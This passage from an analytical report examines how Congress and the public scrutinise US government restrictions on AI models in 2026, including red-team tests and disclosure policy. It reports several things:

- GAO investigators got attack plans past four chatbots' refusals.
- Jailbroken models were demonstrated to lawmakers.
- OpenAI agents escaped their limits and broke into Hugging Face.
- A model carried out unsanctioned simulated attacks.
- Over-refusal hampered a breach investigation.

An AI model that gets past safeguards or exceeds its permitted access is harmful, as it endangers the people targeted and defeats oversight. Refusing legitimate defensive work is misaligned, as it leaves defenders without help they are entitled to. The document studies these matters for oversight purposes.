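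The first request in the senators' letter was for the public standards that officials use to judge a model. None of the offices immediately responded to questions about the letter, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026). Six weeks after the request, their party's Senate leader was still complaining that the testing framework was secret.

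The lack of information also weakened the senators' account of June. They wrote that the government's concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", but that description came from Anthropic. They argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and mentioned that a Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the order. The rise may show what investors expected, but it doesn't show that any customer switched.

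Some letters have legal force. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), the government must give a responsible committee information it has obtained under the export control act if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. On 23 July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power, presumably this one, to demand that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, provide information about chips reaching China (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

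None of the four House members held the right position to use this provision. Even a request from Warren about Fable 5 might have produced little, because officials could argue that neither Amazon's warning nor the results of their own tests of the model were obtained under the export control act. The same section generally forbids members to disclose what a company submitted in confidence, unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

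### Private and classified briefings

In a briefing, members can ask follow-up questions and hear things that nobody would put in a public letter. Both officials and developers give briefings. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new models and the consequences for cybersecurity, according to an Axios report relayed by Anews. These were among the first such briefings, and a committee aide called them "proactive engagement". The developers knew the models best, but they also had an interest in how Congress would regulate them.

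Around the same time, committee members watched a demonstration of jailbroken models answering questions about violent attacks. Representative August Pfluger, a Republican, called it "very scary" and said AI needs guardrails. After such a demonstration, members still have to ask how often the models give such answers and whether a search engine would have produced the same information.

After the summer's incidents, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that he wanted senior officials to cover how the administration tests frontier models, how it keeps American technology from China, and how it will defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. His 14 September statement gave no date for a briefing and did not say that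 the administration had agreed to one.

Members of Congress can make little public use of what they hear in a classified session. They don't need a security clearance, but members of the House must swear an oath of secrecy before they see classified material. A member of either chamber who reveals it risks punishment by colleagues. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. A member who did the same today might avoid prosecution, but the agencies would probably share much less with them afterwards.

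Suppose officials told senators in a closed briefing why they suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. A senator who thought the evidence was weak could not publicly explain why or show the evidence to an outside engineer. Any comment on news reports of the suspicion could confirm what the officials had said, so the senator might even have to stop discussing those reports, though a colleague who had skipped the briefing could still discuss them freely.

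In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about the bulk collection of telephone records.

The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release classified information it holds. If the president objects within five days, the matter can go to the full Senate. This procedure is hard to use in a dispute that may last 18 days. Members will usually do better to ask officials for an unclassified summary before the session ends. They can also ask in public whether officials compared the model with its competitors, since a yes or no should not reveal how the government got its information.

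### Hearings

An official questioned at a hearing has to answer or decline to answer in public. When Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. But he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

Kessler also explained that the order had not gone through interagency review because an "is informed" letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review licence applications alongside BIS. Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement with less consultation than it needs to grant a licence.

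This was more than Commerce had publicly told the four House members in nearly a month. But Kessler was poorly placed to answer questions about the evidence because, by his own account, CAISI had done the assessments. A member who wanted to know what CAISI had tested and when would have to question its officials, and its director resigned that month. House members normally get five minutes each to question a witness, so an official can easily use up the time or refer them elsewhere. The hearing was also about the BIS budget, so members had to divide their time among Fable 5, chips and undersea cables.

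Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the process in the June executive order. He had now said publicly that the government might use export controls against a company that declined to volunteer. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

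Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler presented the order more favourably, as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Officials had not yet published any such standards.

Australian legislators also held a hearing on 6 October about OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare statistics portal. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from government emails tabled in parliament, which record times and names that officials may honestly misremember at a hearing. American committees would learn a good deal about 12 June from similar records, such as call logs and the drafts of Lutnick's letter.

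### Congress's own investigators

Congress can also produce evidence without asking the executive for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, usually audits federal programmes. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked it to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI tools. In spring 2026, GAO investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most widely used tools. GAO published the results on 18 November.

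The investigators wrote two scenarios, one about mass casualties and one about economic damage from an attack on the electricity grid. They randomly assigned each of the four platforms to one scenario, two per scenario, according to MeriTalk (2026). All four platforms refused some requests at first, but the investigators got usable attack information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. Two platforms later removed parts of the chat histories, and another suspended an investigator's account after testing ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which platform gave which answers.

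Four successes in four trials are consistent with a wide range of success rates. If the true chance of success is q, the chance of four successes in a row is q⁴, which is about 2.6% at q = 40% and drops quickly at lower values of q. The exact 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% for error at each end, therefore runs from about 40% to 100%. Even this interval depends on treating the four tests as repetitions of one experiment, although the platforms and scenarios differed. Each platform had one success in one trial, so the interval for any single platform runs from 2.5% to 100%.

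GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests included too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the platforms. Anthropic also objected that the tests did not show that AI added any capability, because GAO had not measured what people could achieve without it (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK, GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

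The investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO judged the plans "largely viable" after consulting experts, although some of the answers contained errors and the investigators could not safely test every step. Hassan said that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. That goes further than the tests showed, because they did not measure how well someone without the investigators' skills would do.

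The result still shows that in spring 2026, determined investigators could get past the safeguards of all four platforms within a working day or two, without help from the developers. One success per platform is enough to refute a claim that its safeguards reliably stop such requests. The developers did not know about the tests, so they could not have prepared for them.

The companies' own figures help show how the safeguards could work most of the time and still fail. GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company, whose staff said about a third had produced refusals and another third harmless answers. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and identified three that fell short of its policies. That is less than 1%, but an attacker willing to send hundreds of prompts may need only a few bad answers.

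OpenAI also says that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind those three responses, but GAO has not verified this. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the spring. Roughly half a year passed between the tests and their publication, so GAO's work would have been too slow to guide a decision during the 18 days when Fable 5 was offline. GAO is better suited to checking afterwards how a department reached its decision, and Congress could ask it to do that for the June order.

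### Subpoenas

A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. In practice the majority party controls this power, through the committee's chair or a vote. The inquiries into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began with requests instead. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for details of this and other incidents. On the same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

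OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. But OpenAI decided what went into that report, and the outside researchers it invited looked only at one week in July. Legislators could subpoena the alerts and internal messages from May and June, when OpenAI staff first saw agents escaping their limits and let the testing continue. If OpenAI satisfied Van Hollen's request, the information would go to agencies that might not share it with senators.

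State attorneys general have gone further. Fifteen questioned OpenAI about the incident in the summer, and California's attorney general subpoenaed the company before suing it in November. An attorney general can go to court only over a broken law. A congressional committee can investigate legal conduct too, but it can then only publish its findings, propose a law or refer the matter to prosecutors.

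Subpoenas work less well against the executive branch. If an official refuses and the president claims executive privilege, Congress can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can sue instead, which takes time. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

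A committee investigating the June order might therefore do better to start with the companies. Amazon has its report on Fable 5, and Anthropic has a copy of what it believes to be the same report. Neither company can claim executive privilege, and Anthropic has already shown its copy to an outside expert. The committee would learn what Amazon had found, but not whether officials had other evidence.

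### Funding conditions

Congress can refuse to fund an activity or attach conditions to the funding. At the July hearing, BIS was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Members could have offered part of the increase on condition that BIS report every "is informed" letter about an AI model to the responsible committees within a few days, with the evidence in a classified annex if necessary. They could also give CAISI more than its $10 million a year and require it to publish summaries of its tests.

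Kessler wanted the money, so a condition on it would have some force. But cutting BIS's budget would also weaken its efforts to keep advanced chips out of China, and many members already consider those efforts too lenient. A condition also takes effect only if both chambers pass the spending bill and the president signs it. An administration may read a vague condition narrowly, so Congress would have to specify the report's deadline, its contents and the committees that receive it.

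Keith Self, a Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not mean more national security.

### New law and the next Congress

Only legislation can change who may restrict a model and on what evidence. After the June order, members of both parties saw a chance to pass it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said he would support mandatory government reviews of new models, and Senator Todd Young, a Republican, said that recent events could "conceivably" bring members together on a review system. But Politico found that some Democrats preferred to wait for the November elections, hoping to win a majority and write the rules themselves.

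FedScoop reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the Congress that opens in January 2027. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, says one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She also wants companies to test models more rigorously before release and to report illegal activity to the police.

Bills that have not become law by January expire, and their sponsors must introduce them again. These include the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on foreigners' remote use of American technology. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a broad federal framework that would override state AI laws but not require government review of new models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill in September. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause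 advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

In June, the executive restricted a model, and the responsible committees in Congress learned of it from the newspapers. Neither proposal, as described in the press, deals directly with this problem. A law could fix it without settling how strictly to regulate AI. It could require prompt notice to Congress, a statement of the evidence, and a date on which any emergency restriction expires unless officials renew it. Trahan said after the order that such decisions should follow clear rules "grounded in technical facts", and the five senators asked the administration to help Congress write a statutory framework.

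The president can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. When a reporter asked Warren in June about the chances of a federal AI law, she said they would be high "if it weren't for Donald Trump". The change of majority will therefore probably affect investigations more than legislation. Members such as Warren and Meeks, who could only complain or ask in 2026, would ordinarily become committee chairs, able to call hearings and with a much better chance of issuing a subpoena.

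## What the public is told

Members of the public depend on leaks and on what officials and companies publish. They can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and sue if an agency refuses, but they can't question an official at a hearing or read a classified annex. Officials seldom have a good reason to withhold an entire finding, though they often have one to withhold part of it.

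### What officials could safely publish

Some facts about a test would help an attacker much more than others.

| Fact | What an attacker gains | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place, when, and who ran it | Almost nothing, though competitors may learn of an unreleased model | People know there is a result to ask about |
| The version tested and the safeguards that were on | Very little | Customers can tell whether the result applies to the model they use |
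| How severe the result was | Before a fix, a hint about which model to attack; afterwards, little | People can judge whether the response was proportionate |
| The remedy | Little, unless it reveals how a classifier works | Customers know whether they are still exposed |
| The method, such as the exact prompts | Possibly a ready-made attack | Other researchers can reproduce the result |

Severity is the hardest of these to handle. If officials announced that a named model had a serious, unfixed jailbreak, attackers would know where to search. Officials could instead announce the test immediately and publish the jailbreak's severity once the developer has fixed it.

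NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model, shows how much officials can publish without disclosing the method. The testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers also list the simulation's limits, such as that no one was defending the network.

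Because NIST published the counts, readers can judge how strong the evidence is. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten full-attack attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. One of the best models succeeded in six of ten, which is compatible with 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the full-attack results alone don't firmly establish that Kimi K3 is worse. The browser results are much stronger evidence.

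In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic eventually published something about every item in the table, including the gist of Amazon's method, while the government published no test results.

### The halt in CAISI's public reports

In early May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation that placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Within a week, the details had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed sources later said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order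 on AI testing.

By about 9 June, a week after President Trump signed that order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments. Hsiao (2026) relayed the news on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Congress began asking about the halt in August.

Officials do not appear to have publicly explained the halt. The sources quoted by Hindustan Times said it would apply while the government implemented the executive order. They also said some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model evaluation. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together. If the halt was only meant to last until the new testing framework was ready, CAISI should have been free to publish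 again in August.

The halt was never total. On 17 July NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese model, and the Kimi K3 report followed six days later. In mid-November, NIST's list of AI news contained no newer model assessment, although the centre had published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. A November report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes the centre as having "stopped publishing its research". That seems roughly right for model assessments since July, but wrong as a description of the whole period since June.

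The GLM-5.2 report helps readers judge the June order. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June, four days after Fable 5 went offline, and CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading American model from February. A foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore soon download a substitute about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

Public reports on American models had been rare even before the halt. In early June, the recent model evaluations on NIST's list covered DeepSeek, and the joint tests of American models dated from when CAISI was the AI Safety Institute. The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. CAISI had apparently kept most of its work private without any order to stop publishing.

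On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify blocking the reports and to reply by 1 September. His main complaint was that CAISI no longer published findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. According to NIST, CAISI had found in its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. Khanna also cited the Kimi K3 report, so he knew that CAISI could still publish something.

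### The unpublished testing framework

A White House official said the government had finished the executive order's voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details shortly before a briefing on 4 August. The framework was still secret on 10 September, and CBS News found that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say which companies had taken part.

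The US government has classified the benchmark that determines which models count as frontier models, but not the framework itself, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. A White House spokesperson said officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for records of the federal government's review of frontier AI, according to Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. It asked four agencies for the evaluation framework, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the rules on access to models, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI*. The government responded with 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly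 revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but as of early November the administration was declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework does not appear to have become public since.

Publishing the framework would probably be safer than publishing a test result, because rules for running a review need not contain a working attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could withhold anything useful for a cyberattack and still publish the criteria and the definition of a "covered" model. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models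 early. Officials do have a reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the exact threshold might tune a model to score just below it, but this hardly justifies withholding the terms of participation.

Semafor's *View* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that the government is still learning how to evaluate these models and has little to hide yet, and that the framework mainly gives it early warning of new capabilities, which could be valuable for both cyberattack and defence. If that is right, customers shouldn't treat a government review as a safety certificate, and the government could tell them so without revealing any secrets.

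Secrecy also causes practical problems. A company that the White House has not briefed doesn't know the terms when it decides whether to volunteer. If a reviewed model later causes harm, customers can't tell whether the testers missed the danger or never looked for it.

### What fills the gap

Companies often describe government reviews of their models when officials don't. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review and called the process "productive". Customers can't tell from this how many problems, if any, the testers found. The public learned more about Astra that month from UK AISI's report that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in a simulation than from the American review.

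Company documents are often the most detailed source, and a company may face legal trouble if it publishes something false. But the company chooses which findings to include. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing or reported its findings confidentially.

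Officials also post about models on social media. The posts appear quickly and under the official's name, so people can hold the official to them, but they tend to support whatever policy the official is defending. Lutnick wrote that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", in a post quoted by Damus (2026). He was right, but he left out that the model had completed an entire simulated attack and that its safeguards had not prevented this. Readers could find both facts in the published report. When David Sacks posted in June that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix a jailbreak, readers had no government report to check his claim against.

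Leaks can reveal things that neither companies nor officials want to announce. Without them, the public might not have learned that CAISI had orders to stop publishing. But people who leak often favor one side in a dispute, and readers can't tell which. The sources on the halt described a struggle over who should evaluate models, and some may have been involved in it. An argument is also easier for a leaker to describe than a test, so leaked accounts tend to omit the number of attempts and the comparison with other models. Claims can also grow as others repeat them, as the suspicion about a China-linked group and Mythos did in June.

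Findings that embarrass both the developer and the administration are the least likely to reach the public. Neither has a reason to announce them, so they will probably come out only if someone risks leaking them.

### Attackers, candour and mistakes

Publishing working prompts clearly helps attackers. A less obvious argument against publication is that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. In 2026 the Pentagon's testing office removed its weapons reports from public view, and an official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the office is legally required to publish its annual reports. Critics suspect the real aim is to reduce oversight, since the Pentagon had already cut the office's staff by about 74%.

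A series of reports on AI models could similarly show attackers which developer's safeguards are weakest, and for which requests. But anyone with an account can already try to jailbreak a released model, whereas a foreign army can't easily test an American missile system. This argument is therefore stronger for weapons and unreleased models than for models the public can use.

Publication may also make developers less candid, especially after California's lawsuit against OpenAI. A government could promise to keep a developer's own admissions confidential and still publish what its testers found, but a developer embarrassed by the findings could refuse the next test. A developer that releases its weights has less leverage because testers can download the model without asking. This may be one reason CAISI's public reports have mostly been about Chinese models.

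The main argument for publishing findings is that outsiders can't correct what they haven't seen. The red-teaming study that NIST shelved after its October 2024 event also identified weaknesses in a federal standard for assessing AI risks, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). Companies using the standard could have benefited from knowing its faults. More recently, Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order. If CAISI had published even a short summary, people could have compared its findings with the reasons officials gave for the order.

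A government can often give critics enough information to spot a mistake without helping attackers, who mainly want the method. It can publish the version tested, the number of attempts and the results for other models. Doing both is harder when the mistake is in the method itself, as with UK AISI's faulty prompts in July. Someone independent then has to see the details in confidence.

### Compromises that already exist

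A government can publish test results without naming the models. The Government Accountability Office did this with its chatbot tests, and the text of the Kimi K3 report doesn't name its strongest American models. Developers may cooperate more readily if names are withheld. Neither attackers nor customers learn which model is weakest, and careful developers share the blame with careless ones. Anonymity makes more sense for a problem that affects the whole industry than for one that leads a government to restrict a single model.

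UK AISI often names models and gives detailed figures, as it did after its July accident, but it chooses what to publish. It could partly make up for this by listing every test it has finished, even if some results stay secret, and adding tests of unreleased models once those models launch. Outsiders could then at least see how much it had left unpublished.

California keeps individual incident reports confidential. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information that leaves out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This protects candour well, but customers may wait a year to learn of a danger. There are also few frontier developers, so if only one reports an escaped agent, a detailed summary will identify the company to anybody who follows the news, and a vague one will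 be of little use. The summaries will probably be better for showing whether incidents are becoming more common than for warning about particular dangers.

Security researchers have long set deadlines for disclosing flaws in ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. If a fix arrives in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, but no technical details. The public can then learn early that a problem exists, and the maker can't keep it secret indefinitely by doing nothing.

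Ninety days may be longer than a developer needs to fix a jailbreak, because the developer can update a model on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything. But a fix may block one wording and miss another, and the same technique may work on other companies' models. Testers might therefore have to keep some methods secret for much longer, particularly those that produce instructions for weapons.

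These difficulties mostly concern the method. A government could still announce within a week that a test took place, then publish the severity and remedy once the problem is fixed or at a set deadline, whichever comes first. When it takes a model away from customers, as in June, it has little reason to wait even a week to name the type of danger and explain what the developer must do to end the restriction.

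## What happens after a government acts on narrow evidence

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after it went on sale, and customers went without it for 18 days. People soon made large claims about the consequences, from weaker cyber defences to a windfall for a Chinese competitor, but hardly anyone measured them. The best measurements of a shutdown's effects come from Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, and even those are hard to reconcile with one another.

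### Customers

Anthropic left its other models running, so most customers could go back to an older one. Customers had also had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes widespread frustration, but nobody appears to have published how many customers lost work or how much it cost them. The harm was probably worst for firms that had built Fable 5 into something they sell, such as Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued.

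The classifier that Anthropic added to block Amazon's technique stayed in place after the order ended, and the company says it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic gives no rate, but even a small one can matter. As a made-up example, suppose programmers send a million harmless requests and attackers send 100. If the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks rises from 1% to 2%, it interrupts about 10,000 more of the programmers' requests to stop at most 100 of the attackers'. Each interruption is fairly mild, because the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

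A developer can later reduce the number of harmless requests that a classifier blocks. Anthropic has since retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, a separate system, and says it now blocks many fewer of them.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an order objecting to the way OpenAI collected and used personal data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March until 28 April, when OpenAI met the authority's demands, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). Because the order came suddenly and applied to only one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

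In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They took the change in Italians' activity after the order and subtracted the change among Austrian and French users over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, should cancel out anything that affected all three countries equally. They reported that Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

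That figure covers only "releases", finished versions of a program that other people can install, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day about 2.4% of these users made a release, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points, or about half. The standard error implies a 95% interval for the fall of roughly a tenth to nine tenths of the usual rate. The researchers found no significant change in their broader measures of output, or among users who listed no organisation. This was the only significant result among the 16 comparisons in their main table. With 16 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false positive more than half the time, although releases were the measure the researchers preferred.

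Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). In it, they followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the order and four after it, and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant change in overall output. Their standard error implies a range from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the chance that an Italian user produced anything on a given day, so the order almost certainly did not halve ordinary programming work.

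The new results differ by users' experience. Users with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks), but this result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The ChatGPT of 2023 may have given beginners code with errors they could not spot, or it may have distracted them. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no data on how people used it.

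The researchers also looked for signs that Italians were bypassing the block, using the other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without it. Google searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on a standardised index on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, a hard-to-detect way into an anonymous network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, and some people who searched for a VPN may not have used one.

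These results are a poor guide to the effects of the June order. The study covers only public projects during four days of a four-week shutdown. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built partly by OpenAI, stayed available throughout. Programmers also rely on AI much more than they did in 2023, so losing a leading model presumably disrupts their work more now. Fable 5's customers could not regain access with a VPN, because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere. If the company had been able to block only foreigners, the Italian experience suggests that some of them would have tried to get around the restriction within days.

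A second group of economists, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, studied the stock market in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. They compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell shares also widened, especially for companies that few analysts follow. Analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a peer-reviewed paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, reports that Italian analysts' reports also contained less text that appeared to be written by AI.

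The finding about analysts is fairly convincing because it comes from comparing analysts who followed the same company, only some of whom could use ChatGPT. The 8.7% is harder to believe as a measure of lost work. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, a month without any profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. So investors must have feared a much longer ban or further restrictions, or something else was lowering the price of the same shares that April.

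In *A cautionary tale*, Savat (2023) quotes Jeremy Bertomeu, one of these economists, as complaining that the Garante had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". Bertomeu said regulators should weigh costs against benefits. His data concern the costs, but judging the order would also require an estimate of what Italians gained when OpenAI changed how it handled their data.

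### Security defenders

On 14 June, two days after the order, security executives and experts wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift it. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, and a day later Bloomberg Government counted more than 100. The signatories came from companies including Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and Google. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

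The signatories knew what they used the models for, so their complaint about losing them deserves some weight. They were less able to judge the risk, since Amazon's report was not public and most of them had presumably not read it. The two halves of their claim are also in some tension, because if these models find flaws much better than any others, attackers would want them too. The signatories could answer that attackers would face Fable 5's safeguards and could not get Mythos 5 at all, but officials doubted that those protections would hold.

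Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers fully exploit frontier AI, and that the order shortened it. She also predicted that blunt restrictions would slow software repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Companies could have tested the first prediction by counting the flaws they found and fixed before, during and after the 18 days, but none appears to have published such a count.

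Safeguards hindered a defender in one concrete case, although the June order did not cause it. According to the five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents because American frontier models refused too many of its requests. A classifier may not be able to distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's when both contain stolen passwords and malicious code. Officials who demand stricter safeguards after a jailbreak should therefore expect some defenders to switch models.

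### Anthropic

Anthropic does not appear to have published what the suspension cost it. It told regulators earlier in June that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Quartz (2026). At that rate it would earn about $2.3 billion in 18 days. The loss must have been far smaller, since the company kept selling its other models and Fable 5 was new. The talks also took up weeks of its senior staff's time.

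Restricting foreign employees could have done more lasting damage. Peter Alexander of the consultancy Z-Ben Advisors estimated that about 40% of AI engineers in the United States have Chinese origins, and warned that the policy could drive some of them to Chinese companies. His estimate is based on origin, not legal status, so the order directly affected fewer people than that. Nobody has published a count of engineers who left because of the order.

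### A Chinese competitor's shares

The senators also wrote that the share price of "an entity-listed Chinese lab", meaning one under American trade restrictions, roughly doubled after the order. CyberScoop, reporting their claim, wrote that the price "nearly doubled" while Anthropic was under export controls. The senators did not name the company or their source, but the description fits Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, whose shares trade in Hong Kong.

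| Date in 2026 | Zhipu share price | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | HK$1,993 (day's high) | A two-week slide was about to begin |
| 12 June | HK$1,097 at close | The US order came hours after trading ended |
| 15 June | HK$1,457 at close | First trading day after the order and after the launch of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
| 17–18 June | Up another 42% | Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights |
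| 22 June | HK$2,980 (day's high) | GLM-5.2 had come second in a coding ranking |
| 24 June | HK$2,174 at close | Bloomberg reported that Zhipu might sell new shares |
| 7 July | HK$1,610 at close | The order had ended a week earlier |

The senators' arithmetic is right, since the price on 24 June was almost exactly twice the last price before the order. But the rise looks more remarkable because they measured it from a low price. Zhipu's shares had just fallen 45% from their May high because investors expected early shareholders to sell when a restriction on selling ended in July, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). The price on 24 June was only 9% above that high.

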